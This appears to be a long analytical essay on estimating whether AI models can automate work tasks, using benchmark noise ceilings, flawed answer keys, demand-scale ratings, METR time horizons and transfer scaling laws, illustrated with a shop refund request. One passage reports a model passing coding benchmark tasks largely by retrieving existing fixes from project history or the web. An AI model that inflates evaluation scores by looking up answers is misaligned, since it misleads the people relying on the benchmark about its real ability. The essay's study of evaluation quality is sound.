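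An expert may still overlook details that mislead a model. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, added a red herring to the tasks. Accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points overall, and by about 21 on tasks that a model had solved at least half the time without the red herring. The models' own difficulty ratings barely tracked their success, except on the very hardest tasks. For example, a customer who writes about her cracked kettle may also mention a toaster she bought last year and a late delivery in March. The representative can easily ignore both, so the evaluator may not realize that they could make the message harder for a model.

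People also misjudge how much AI helps with easy work. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants expected AI to speed up 18 of 24 short tasks. AI saved about 26 seconds on the difficult tasks and no measurable time on the easy ones. Speed is different from whether a model can do a task, but people again expected too much from AI where the work looked simple.

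### What does a solved benchmark prove?

A high benchmark score can also be misleading, because it depends on the answer key as well as the model.

If a benchmark has 500 questions and its answer key is wrong on 40 of them, a model that answers every question correctly scores 460, or 92%. This is the noise ceiling. A model that makes five mistakes on the questions with correct keys scores 91%, but it overtakes the perfect model if it also happens to match the key's wrong answers on six of the other 40. This benchmark therefore can't show whether a model errs once in 100 cases or once in 1,000. A score of 97% should make the evaluator suspicious, because the model must have matched at least 25 wrong answers. The key may have been in its training data, or the model may make the same mistakes as whoever wrote the key.

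Ambiguous questions also lower the score a perfect model can expect, because it may lose the point when two answers are defensible and the key accepts only one. People lose such points too, which lowers the human score a model must match to count as solving the benchmark. The language researcher made this objection to SuperGLUE, on which the best systems of 2020 had roughly caught up with people. The researcher thought this happened more because the people who took the test were unreliable than because the models were reliable.

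In the researcher's experience, nearly every language benchmark had at least one of three faults:

- It is easier than real use. The researcher put most question-answering and reading tests in this group, and assumed that any benchmark was too easy unless its makers had deliberately searched for questions that models get wrong.
- Its labels are too ambiguous or inconsistent. People label the questions in isolation, with no business purpose to settle doubtful cases. An example is RTE, which asks whether one statement follows from another.
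- It is too artificial to be useful. The questions are hard and people agree on the answers, but nobody has an obvious use for the skill. The Winograd questions about pronouns belong here. Some benchmarks also get their high agreement by dropping the questions on which people disagreed, and real work still contains those.

The researcher allowed for exceptions when a benchmark closely matches something a company needs. For example, one benchmark involves judging whether two questions on the website Quora mean the same thing, which Quora has to know to merge duplicates.

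Finnveden replied that few-shot scores are harder to game, and that benchmark questions are harder than ordinary work because their makers select them for difficulty. Winograd's sentences were chosen because their pronouns are ambiguous, so working out a pronoun in a random sentence from a conversation must be easier on average. He had in mind questions about ordinary exchanges, such as whether the speaker is happy or is asking for a cheeseburger, not a full conversation with a hostile examiner.

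The researcher disagreed about the selection. Benchmarks become popular when they are easy to use and leave room for steady progress, so they need to be difficult but not too difficult. Models got high scores on MultiNLI, another test of whether one statement follows from another, but five minutes of trying them out was enough to find easy examples they failed on. The researcher also mentioned the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences with their grammar marked up. Models' error rates on it had fallen below the estimated error rate of the markup, but nobody thought this had solved grammar.

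Finnveden's argument is convincing for pronouns, where the test and the work involve the same task and differ only in difficulty. It is much weaker for a subtask with no counterpart on any test. Selecting the hardest pronouns for a benchmark doesn't make it a better test of when to ask a customer for a photograph. His point about few-shot scores addresses patterns that a model picks up from finetuning examples, but not cases where the model saw the test itself in its training text or can look up the answers.

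### The audits of 2026

Faulty answer keys and leaked answers both came up in the benchmarks that AI companies used to measure programming ability. One of these, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks from real software projects. A model changes the code, and automated tests, which serve as the answer key, check whether the change works. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 after people had reviewed every task.

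In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Useful Machines reports that OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, before counting any flaws in the 362 tasks outside the audit. If those flaws blocked every correct solution, a model with no prior knowledge of the tasks could score at most about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the flawed tasks would then explain most of the remaining gap to 100%. OpenAI also said the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen its tasks in training.

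OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some were too strict, too vague or misleading, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15% to 24%. Some were unsolvable because the tests demanded the exact class names that the original programmers had chosen. The noise ceiling would be about 70% on OpenAI's estimate and between 76% and 85% on the audit's.

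Claude Opus 4.8 scored above all of these, in large part because it looked up answers. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, describes a June study in which the coding company Cursor found that the model had retrieved the existing fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successes. When Cursor blocked both sources, the score dropped from 87.1% to 73.0%. That is still a little above OpenAI's implied ceiling, so either some "broken" tasks are still passable or the model remembered some fixes from training.

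Broken tests can make a benchmark look unsolved when models have the ability it measures, while leaked answers can make it look solved when models lack that ability. Checking SWE-bench Verified by hand before its release did not prevent these faults, so careful construction is not enough reason to trust a benchmark's score.

Even with a sound answer key, a model may not perform the same way every time. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models three times each as tools for automating medical assessments. Several were flawless whenever they finished the task but failed completely on at least one run. Someone who had seen only a good run would have ranked these models among the best.

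### Grading the refund request by eye

The table gives one evaluator's grades for the customer with the cracked kettle. "Easier" means easier than questions that models already answer well.

| Subtask | Closest benchmark questions | Grade | Where two careful people could disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand what the customer wants | What an ambiguous pronoun refers to; whether a statement follows from a text | Easier | Whether an angry message that never mentions money asks for a refund |
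| Find the order and the rule | Finding a fact in a passage, or noticing that it is missing | About equal | Whether searching an order system is like searching a passage |
| Decide whether the rule allows a refund | Whether a statement follows from a text, plus subtracting dates | Easier if the case is clear | Whether the kettle that cracked on first use counts as damaged in delivery |
| Make the refund in the company's system | None among the language tests | No grade | Whether a few clicks need a comparison at all |
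| Choose what to do next | None among the language tests | Harder | Whether to grade a routine request or an unusual one |

The grade for understanding the customer is the safest because Finnveden's argument fits its comparison best. The customer's message is probably less ambiguous than a sentence written to be ambiguous. But it could still contain the sort of irrelevant detail that lowered scores on the economics exam, so the evaluator should consider a long, rambling message as well as a tidy one.

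For the refund decision, the evaluator has to say which requests the grade covers. "Easier" is a reasonable grade when the kettle arrived cracked and the customer wrote the next day. When the kettle cracked on first use, two managers might decide differently, which limits how closely a model can be expected to match the shop's past decisions. Even if a model agreed with those decisions as often as the managers agree with each other, the owner might still not know whether it decides well.

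Evaluators are most likely to misjudge the subtask of making the refund, because a representative does it in seconds and they may grade it "easier" for that reason. Participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's study went wrong by treating what is easy for people as easy for the model. Without a similar question that models have answered, the evaluator has nothing to compare the subtask with and should leave the grade blank.

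The choosing subtask is graded "harder" because it includes noticing that something is wrong, such as a second order that also fits the customer's description. An evaluator who thought only of routine requests would see a fixed sequence of steps and might grade it "easier". The table would then have no "harder" grades, but the request still wouldn't pass, because the refund itself has no grade.

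## Can difficulty be measured instead of judged by eye?

People misjudge difficulty in predictable ways, so researchers have tried to replace their impressions with a common scale for scoring both pieces of work and test questions. Early versions link jobs to benchmarks through the abilities that both require. Later versions rate how much of each ability a question demands, or record how long a skilled person takes.

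### From benchmarks to occupations by way of abilities

A benchmark such as ImageNet, which tests recognising objects in photographs, looks very different from a work task such as "Calculate prices, costs or budgets". One way to connect benchmarks with work tasks is through the abilities they require. For example, reading a customer's email and translating a paragraph both take language comprehension, so progress on a translation benchmark is somewhat relevant to reading the email.

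Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, built a widely used score on this idea. It combines ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and reading comprehension, with the 52 abilities that O\*NET rates for each occupation:

1. Crowd workers judge how closely each application is related to each ability.
2. Adding up an ability's ratings over the ten applications gives its exposure, A.
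3. O\*NET supplies the level L at which an occupation needs the ability, and the ability's importance I. The occupation's score is then

exposure = Σ(A × L × I) / Σ(L × I),

where the sums run over the 52 abilities. Suppose a job used only two. Written comprehension has an exposure of 0.8 and a weight (L × I) of 12, while arm strength has an exposure of 0.2 and a weight of 4. The job scores (0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 4) / 16 = 0.65.

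A high score on this measure means that AI is relevant to the job, and *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025) uses it to rank occupations from most to least exposed. Finnveden's method can't use the score as a measure of difficulty. If the job required a higher level of written comprehension, raising the weight from 12 to 20, the score would rise to 0.70. In Finnveden's method, a higher required level counts against automation, because the model may not reach it.

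The score doesn't include benchmark results either. An earlier version from 2018 did, by fitting a straight line to the progress on each benchmark collected by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, object that progress comes in jumps, at different points on different benchmarks, which makes such trends hard to compare. They instead measure research activity, or how much attention AI researchers give each benchmark.

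Their method uses two tables of correspondences. The first, U, links 59 work tasks to 14 cognitive abilities, and the second, R, links those abilities to 328 benchmarks. In outline, an occupation's score is

score = w × U × R × i,

which is easiest to read from right to left. The list i holds the research activity on each benchmark. Multiplying it by R gives a figure for each of the 14 abilities, and multiplying that by U gives one for each of the 59 tasks. The weights w reflect how much of each task the occupation involves.

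Tolan and colleagues concede that research activity is not necessarily a good guide to progress, since breakthroughs don't always come where researchers put in the most effort. It is also a poor guide to what models can already do. Researchers tend to abandon a benchmark once models have solved it, as they did when SuperGLUE replaced an easier predecessor. If they then moved on to testing a different ability, the score for the one models had just mastered would fall.

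The abilities in the middle can still help an evaluator who can't find a matching benchmark. No ordinary job requires playing chess, but a program that plays it well needs memory and planning, which some jobs also require. For the choosing subtask, the evaluator could look for benchmarks that test planning, even if none involves refunds. The tables can also be read in the other direction, from the abilities an occupation needs to the benchmarks on which AI would have to improve.

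Another exposure score compares the wording of O\*NET's tasks with the text of AI patents, and yet another rates whether tasks are suitable for machine learning. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Autor and colleagues use both alongside Felten and colleagues' measure, and note that each rests on different assumptions about what AI can do. None of the three gives the level of difficulty at which a model starts to fail.

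### Rating what a question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) turned Tolan and colleagues' list of abilities into a method that does measure levels of demand. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which *Nature* published in April 2026, extends the list and gives each ability a scale from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Zhou also led the 2024 study that found almost no level of difficulty at which models were reliable.

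Of the 18 scales, eleven cover thinking skills such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge, and five cover fields of knowledge, from everyday life to the natural sciences. The remaining two are volume, which is based on how long a competent person needs, and atypicality, which is how unlikely it is that the question has appeared elsewhere. The ratings on all 18 make up a question's demand profile. Each question also gets a separate score for how hard its answer is to guess, which is 75% for a question with four options.

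The levels are meant to be absolute. A question is at level 3 if a group of about 1,000 people would almost certainly include somebody who could answer it, and at level 4 if the group would need to be about 10,000. In one of the study's examples, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

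Rating thousands of questions by hand would be slow, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using the written scales with three examples per level. Five people also rated a sample and agreed on consensus ratings, which had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's. The ratings are still judgements, but they are based on written definitions, and the researchers can test whether they predict anything.

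The researchers then measure a model's ability on each scale. For knowledge of the natural sciences, for example, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than this one. They plot the share the model answers correctly at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For Meta's large model Llama-3.1-405B, it was 4.3.

Unlike a benchmark score, this number doesn't depend on the mix of questions. Llama answered 62% of the 3,785 science questions correctly. Repeating the hardest ones 500 times each would lower its score to below 40%, but the curve and the 4.3 would stay the same.

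With an ability and a demand on the same scale, an evaluator can estimate the chance of success. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the standard formula, which comes from the theory of human testing:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − demand))).

The number a sets how sharply success falls off as the demand rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has an ability of 3.5, a question has a demand of 3, and a = 1.5. Then P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5 × 0.5)), or about 0.68, so the model would fail on almost a third of such questions even though its ability is higher than the demand. To reach 99%, the lower end of what Finnveden thought the work required, its ability would have to exceed the demand by about 3.1 levels. Anyone who judges that a subtask looks easier therefore also needs to estimate how much easier it is.

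Most questions make several demands at once. One formula in the study turns each difference between ability and demand into a probability, with the parameter a set to 1, and averages these probabilities together with the chance of guessing. Another parameter, r, determines how much the lowest value counts. When r is very low, the result approaches that lowest value, which resembles Finnveden's rule that a single subtask can prevent a whole job from being automated. When r = 1, the result is an ordinary average, so strengths fully offset weaknesses. The published results cover r = 0, 0.25 and 1, and 0.25 was best at telling successes from failures. A serious weakness had the largest effect, but strengths elsewhere partly offset it. Zhou and colleagues report no results for negative values of r, which would come closest to Finnveden's rule.

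### How well do the ratings predict?

For their main test, the researchers trained a statistical program to predict each of 15 models' results from the demand ratings, then applied it to questions left out of the training. The program's score is the chance that it gives better odds of success to a randomly drawn question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and separating successes from failures perfectly scores 1. The table shows averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

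| What the program uses | New questions from familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demands and guessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The question's text, read by a finetuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Only volume, atypicality and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

On familiar tasks, a finetuned model does just as well as the demand ratings by reading the question. The ratings are better on work unlike the tests that supplied the data, which is where Finnveden's method needs help. A refund request is closest to the last column, because no benchmark in the study resembles it. The predicted probabilities in that column were still off by only about four percentage points on average. The shop's owner could therefore estimate fairly well how many requests a model would handle, but could predict with much less certainty which ones it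 would get wrong.

The reasoning models' performance was harder to predict. From familiar tasks to unfamiliar benchmarks, the prediction score fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o and from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shortage of hard questions. The best models had success rates well above 0% even at level 5, so the data show little about where they fail. Models have improved a great deal since o1, and the researchers now want to add questions above level 5.

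The profiles also help in choosing which solved benchmarks to rely on. TimeQA and Date Arithmetic, two tests of reasoning about time, make uniformly low demands, so a high score on them is evidence only about easy work. Other benchmarks measure much more than their names suggest. A Chinese civil service exam that is supposed to test logical reasoning also requires considerable competence on most of the other scales. A model that fails it may reason well but lack the knowledge, and the score alone isn't enough to tell whether that is the reason. In a later post, the ADeLe Team, the researchers behind the method, compare what 14 benchmarks are claimed to measure with what they do measure. Nine of them get a validity score of 0%, and the best gets 40%.

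### Measuring difficulty in working time

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, uses a simpler scale that doesn't require a list of abilities. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using 170 tasks, most of them in software. METR has skilled people do the tasks and records their times, then runs a model on each task several times. It fits the same kind of s-shaped curve as before, with the logarithm of human time in place of the demand:

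P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon and b sets the steepness of the curve. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one minute to two minutes lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from one hour to two hours.

The horizons have grown quickly, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) to 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025), according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026). A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the GPT-5 figure is somewhat too high.

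The 50% horizon is the wrong one for the owner, because a shop that got half its refunds wrong would soon close. The 80% horizon is much shorter. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about an hour at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the estimates were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. The newer model's 50% horizon was almost five times as long, but its 80% horizon was less than twice as long, because its success rate fell more gradually as tasks got longer.

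Extending the curves to a 99% success rate gives time horizons of about 36 seconds for the older model and 7 seconds for the newer one. These extrapolations are not reliable measurements, because a few faulty tasks could account for all of a model's errors at that level, just as a faulty answer key limits the score a model can get on a benchmark. They still show that a model can have a long 50% horizon and make many mistakes on short tasks, and that the standard measure is least informative at the reliability Finnveden had in mind.

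Horizons also vary between kinds of work. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied the method to other benchmarks and found that the best models' horizons differed by more than a factor of 100. They were an hour or more on many tests of coding and reasoning, but only about two minutes on tests of visual computer use, in which a model operates programs by looking at the screen and clicking. This was possibly because the models had poor tools for it. The figures predate the current models, but they weaken Finnveden's suggestion that a model which can't reach a company's system any other way could use the screens that people use, because that kind of work had the shortest horizon at the time.

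METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, already has a horizon of at least 16 hours. The shortage of questions above level 5 causes the same problem, because researchers can't find the point where a model fails if they have too few tasks that it fails on.

For short work such as the refund, the end of the scale matters less than what the time measures. Zhou and colleagues point out that a list of ten simple additions is harder to get entirely right than a single one, although it requires no more skill with numbers. A task can take long because it is difficult or because it has many easy parts, and these require different things from a model. Time also depends on who does the work. METR times skilled people who are often new to the project, whereas the representative has used the shop's order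 system for years, so a task that takes her two minutes might take METR's testers ten.

The ADeLe Team argue that a single dimension has limited power to predict and explain. They are promoting a competing method, but the results in the table support them. The program that had only volume, atypicality and guessability scored 0.10 to 0.11 lower than the one with all the ratings. Leaving out those three and keeping the rest lowered the score by less than 0.02. In METR's defence, most benchmark questions are short, while its own tasks range from seconds to many hours, so time is more likely to matter.

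### Is there one general ability?

These disagreements and Finnveden's inference both depend on whether a single general ability explains all of a model's results. If it did, each task could have a single difficulty, and success on any sufficiently hard benchmark would be evidence about the refund task, whatever the benchmark tested. If models have several abilities that vary separately, success is evidence only when the benchmark requires the same abilities as the refund task.

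The Epoch Capabilities Index rates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty with a single number. Epoch AI estimates these numbers from the scores of many models on many benchmarks, using the S-shaped curve from the theory of human testing. This lets it compare models that have no benchmarks in common.

Researchers have also looked for a general ability directly, using factor analysis, which finds a small number of hidden quantities that account for the correlations among many scores. Ilić (2023) found one general factor, which explained 85% of the variation between models. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Burnham (2025), at Epoch AI, used a related technique and found two, general capability and a second factor he named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. Those models were then better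 at using tools to carry out tasks than their results in mathematics and vision would suggest. The refund requires that sort of work, so the second factor matters here even if the first explains more.

The ADeLe Team think the results conflict because factor analyses depend on which models and tests they include. A factor analysis can only detect abilities on which the models differ. If every model in the sample reads English fluently, reading English won't show up as a factor, and neither will an ability that they all lack. For example, if no current model notices inconsistencies in a customer's story, the scores could still fit one general factor almost perfectly, but the owner would lose money to fraud.

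Zhou and colleagues' ability profiles give more direct evidence against a single ability. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length were better at logical and quantitative reasoning, picking out relevant information, and understanding other minds. Small reasoning models could therefore score higher than a much larger model on reasoning but lower on knowledge. The finding about other minds is the weakest because it rests on only about 300 questions.

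But 18 scales may be more than necessary. With only the five most informative scales and guessability, the program scored 0.74 on unfamiliar benchmarks, almost the same as with the full set. Some of the demands also tend to rise together. The evidence fits a strong general tendency for better models to be better at most things, along with a few separate abilities that matter for particular work.

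Even a strong general factor wouldn't be enough for Finnveden's step. It implies that a model which beats another on one test will probably beat it on the next, but not that either model can do a given piece of work. In METR's comparison, for example, horizons for coding and computer use can grow together while one stays far shorter than the other. The Epoch index estimates a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores on it, so placing the refund on that scale would require running models on refunds first, and an owner who could do that wouldn't need the method. Demand ratings avoid this problem because they require only the text of the task.

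Ability may also be the wrong thing to measure for part of the work. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues studied propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways, such as taking risks or answering questions one knows little about. More ability never hurts, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. They therefore model the chance of success by multiplying a rising s-shaped curve by a falling one, so that success is likely only when the propensity is within a certain range. They instructed models from six families to show stronger or weaker propensities and found that propensity and ability together predicted results better than either did alone.

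The choosing subtask has such a band for how often the model hands a case to a colleague. A model that never does so will pay out on false claims, and one that always does so saves nobody any work. Two models with the same abilities could differ in how often they hand cases over, and no comparison of difficulty would reveal that difference.

### The refund request on a demand scale

The table shows how an evaluator could use demand ratings for the customer with the cracked kettle. All the numbers are invented, including the model's ability of 5 on every scale and a = 1.5. For simplicity, each row uses only the scale with the subtask's highest demand rating.

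| Subtask | Scale with the highest demand | Demand | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand what the customer wants | Verbal comprehension | 2 | 98.9% |
| Find the order and the rule | Identifying relevant information | 2 | 98.9% |
| Decide whether the rule allows a refund, kettle cracked on arrival | Logical reasoning | 2 | 98.9% |
| The same decision, kettle cracked on first use | Logical reasoning | 3 | 95.3% |
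| Make the refund in the company's system | None of the 18 | – | – |
| Choose what to do next | Recognising the limits of one's knowledge | 3 | 95.3% |

The choosing subtask now has a number, whereas the comparison by eye only graded it "harder", with no benchmark to support that. The "easier" subtasks now look less safe, because at 98.9% they fall just short of Finnveden's 99%. That result depends on the steepness of the curve, and with a = 2 the same three rows would reach 99.8%. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model is reliable enough therefore has to measure the steepness for that model, which is hardest at the top of the curve.

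Making the refund still has no measured difficulty. The scales cover questions in text, and none rates operating a program. Judging by working time would make a few clicks look easy, the same mistake an evaluator makes by eye. The horizons for computer use are better evidence, but they come from other programs and older models. For this row, the owner needs to run a trial in a copy of the order system.

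The other rows can be more precise if the evaluator rates individual messages instead of whole subtasks. A routine request might rate 1 for how much it demands recognising the limits of one's knowledge, and the model would succeed 99.8% of the time. A message from a customer whose description fits two orders and whose story has changed since her first message might rate 4, and the model's chance of success would drop to 82%. Zhou and colleagues suggest using such predictions to decide when a model should not answer. The shop could rate each message as it arrives and send the riskiest ones to the representative, although on unfamiliar work the predictions would miss some of the requests that go wrong.

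## How much does it matter that the work is unlike what the model was trained on?

Under the demand ratings, two tasks count as equally hard if they require the same abilities at the same levels. Only one of the 18 scales, atypicality, accounts for how familiar a question is likely to be. But a model may do much better on one of two equally demanding tasks because that task resembles its training. Finnveden listed distance from the training objective as one obstacle, but did not say how much extra finetuning it requires. Researchers have since measured how similarity to training affects performance on simple puzzles, and have fitted a formula to one example of the effect. AI developers have also changed what they train models to do.

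### Equally hard for people, but not for a model

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "How" into "Ipx". Anyone who can undo a shift of 13 can also undo a shift of 12, but 13 is over 100 times as common as 12 in internet text because people on forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With a shift of 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

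In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) use this example to argue that a model's original training in autoregression, which means predicting the next word from the words before it, affects its performance even on tasks that seem unrelated to that training. They predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and better when the right answer is a likely piece of text. They expected the likelihood of the input to have a smaller effect.

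"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, such as reversing a list of words, counting letters and forming acronyms. To vary how likely the answer was, it started with 100 sentences from a news site, including "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" Replacing some words with improbable ones of the same length gave sentences like "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Shuffling the words of these sentences produced a third, even less likely set. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

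| Task | What varied | More likely version | Less likely version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a children's word game | The rules of the game | 42% | 23% |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | The input | 21% | 11% |

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of the answer with Bayes' rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one with the highest value of

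P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor is how well the input fits a proposed answer, and the second is how likely that answer is as a piece of text. A cipher has only one right answer, so the second factor would not matter if the model estimated the fit exactly. Its estimate is rarely exact, so several candidates remain. Suppose the fit is 0.9 for the right sentence and 0.1 for a wrong one that is 20 times as likely as text. Multiplying the two factors gives a ratio of 0.9 to 2, so the wrong sentence scores higher. With more precise estimates of 0.99 and 0.01, the ratio would be 0.99 to 0.2, and the right sentence would score higher. These numbers are invented, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a model literally does this calculation.

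The researchers deliberately chose tasks on which they expected mistakes, and used plain prompts that didn't ask the models to work step by step. They therefore claim only that some tasks are harder for these models than others, not that the models can't do them.

For the shop's owner, the effect would matter most where the right answer is unusual. If the shop gave customers 11 days to report damage, a model might write a more common period, such as 30 days. The mistake could be hard to spot because this kind of error replaces unlikely text with likely text, which reads well.

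### What changes when a model reasons first

OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, so its training went beyond predicting text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on a preview version in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Its accuracy at decoding shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It did about as well on the least likely answers as GPT-4 had on likely ones, but its accuracy still depended heavily on how likely the answer was.

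The difference between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words, which is the common version of the task, with 100% accuracy, and from the second letters with 99.9%. Scores this high could hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. On shift ciphers, it did worse with a shift of 12 than with a shift of 13, unless the answer was a very likely piece of text.

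Even where accuracy was nearly equal, o1 produced far more hidden reasoning for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than for the common ones. An owner who pays by the token can therefore pay more for unfamiliar work even when the model gets it right.

Other cipher tests support this. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), with a shift of 12, GPT-4o got at most 36% of answers exactly right on natural text and 20% on random text, while the other models averaged zero. In one example, GPT-4o wrote out the letter substitutions when decoding and got the right answer, but skipped that step when encoding and got it wrong. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that all the models it tested often got names wrong on two of its ciphers. That fits McCoy and colleagues' explanation, because a name is hard to guess from the rest of a message.

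In two experiments from September 2026, reasoning helped newer models with tasks of this kind. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters with 80.3% accuracy without reasoning and 99.3% with a lot of it. Two of the six, both Claude models, made no mistakes either way. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) asked seven models which of two letters appeared more often in a sequence. When they answered at once, they gave too much weight to the last few letters, and in most conditions they did no better than uninformed guessing. When they reasoned first, they weighted all the letters almost equally. Neither experiment compared likely answers with unlikely ones, so the results don't show whether the models still favor likely text.

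An evaluator should check how a model got its benchmark score. If it reasoned at length on the test but the business runs it without reasoning to save money, the score is much weaker evidence of how well it will do on unfamiliar subtasks.

### A formula for distance

None of these experiments shows how much extra training would close the gap. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this for one pair, English text and Python code. They trained some models only on Python, some on text before finetuning them on Python, and some on a mixture of text and code in other programming languages before finetuning them on Python. They compared how well the models predicted new Python code.

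When finetuning data was scarce, the results fitted a simple law:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

- D_T is the effective data transferred. It is the additional Python, in characters, that a model of the same size trained only on Python would have needed to predict Python equally well.
- D_F is the amount of Python used for finetuning, also in characters.
- N is the number of parameters in the model, leaving out those that represent its vocabulary and the positions of words.
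- α describes how strongly the transfer depends on the amount of finetuning data.
- β describes how strongly it depends on the size of the model.
- k is a constant that sets the overall amount of transfer.

For models that began with text, the fitted values were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. For a model with 40 million parameters finetuned on 300,000 characters of Python (perhaps 10,000 short lines), D_F^α is 300,000^0.18, or about 9.68, and N^β is 40,000,000^0.38, or about 774. Multiplying these by 19,000 gives a D_T of about 142 million characters. Training on text first therefore saved about 475 times as much Python as the model saw in finetuning.

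With ten times as many parameters, N^β grows by a factor of 10^0.38, or 2.4, and the saving rises to about 342 million characters. The next table repeats the calculation for models first trained on half text and half code, again with 300,000 characters of Python.

| Earlier training | k | α | β | Data saved, 40 million parameters | Data saved, 400 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 142 million characters | 342 million characters |
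| Half text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 | 546 million characters | 1.3 billion characters |

The formula is only approximate. Hernandez and colleagues estimated from their measurements that the 40-million-parameter model pretrained on text saved about 1,000 times the finetuning data, roughly twice what the formula gives.

The exponent α measures the distance between the two kinds of data, and a smaller α means that they are closer. If α were 0, D_F^α would always be 1 and the saving would not depend on how much Python the model saw in finetuning, because the whole benefit would come from pretraining. With a larger α, more of the benefit depends on finetuning examples that connect what the model knows to the new task. Ten times as much finetuning data increases the saving by a factor of 1.51 for the models pretrained on text, and by only 1.25 for those that had already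 seen other code. The distance from English to Python need not equal the distance from Python to English.

But α alone isn't enough to compare two models. In the table, most of the advantage from other code comes from the larger k. Hernandez and colleagues had expected an even bigger advantage, and concluded that training on the target itself is much better than training on something similar. By analogy, transcripts from other shops may be a poor substitute for this shop's own cases.

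The saving also matters less as the amount of finetuning data grows. If the 40-million-parameter model had 3 million characters of Python instead of 300,000, its training on text would save about 72 times as much Python as it was finetuned on, down from 475 times. With very large amounts of Python, small models trained on text first did worse than models trained only on Python. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the earlier training seems to make the model harder to change.

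An evaluator can't apply the formula to a task such as handling a refund request. Hernandez and colleagues measured how well models predict Python text, not whether they complete a task, and they were unsure whether other pairs of subjects would follow the same law. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) points out that the 2021 work covered only English to Python and did not vary the amount of text in the first stage of training. It uses a different formula with a "transfer gap", which determines how efficient finetuning can be even after unlimited earlier training. Nobody seems to have published a fit of the 2021 law to work tasks or to recent models, so an evaluator can't look up an α for customer service.

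The shop could run a small version of the experiment. Hernandez and colleagues suggest finetuning a model on 1% and then 10% of the available data to decide whether collecting more is worth the expense. The owner would learn something about her own cases without needing a general law.

### When the objective is a checked result

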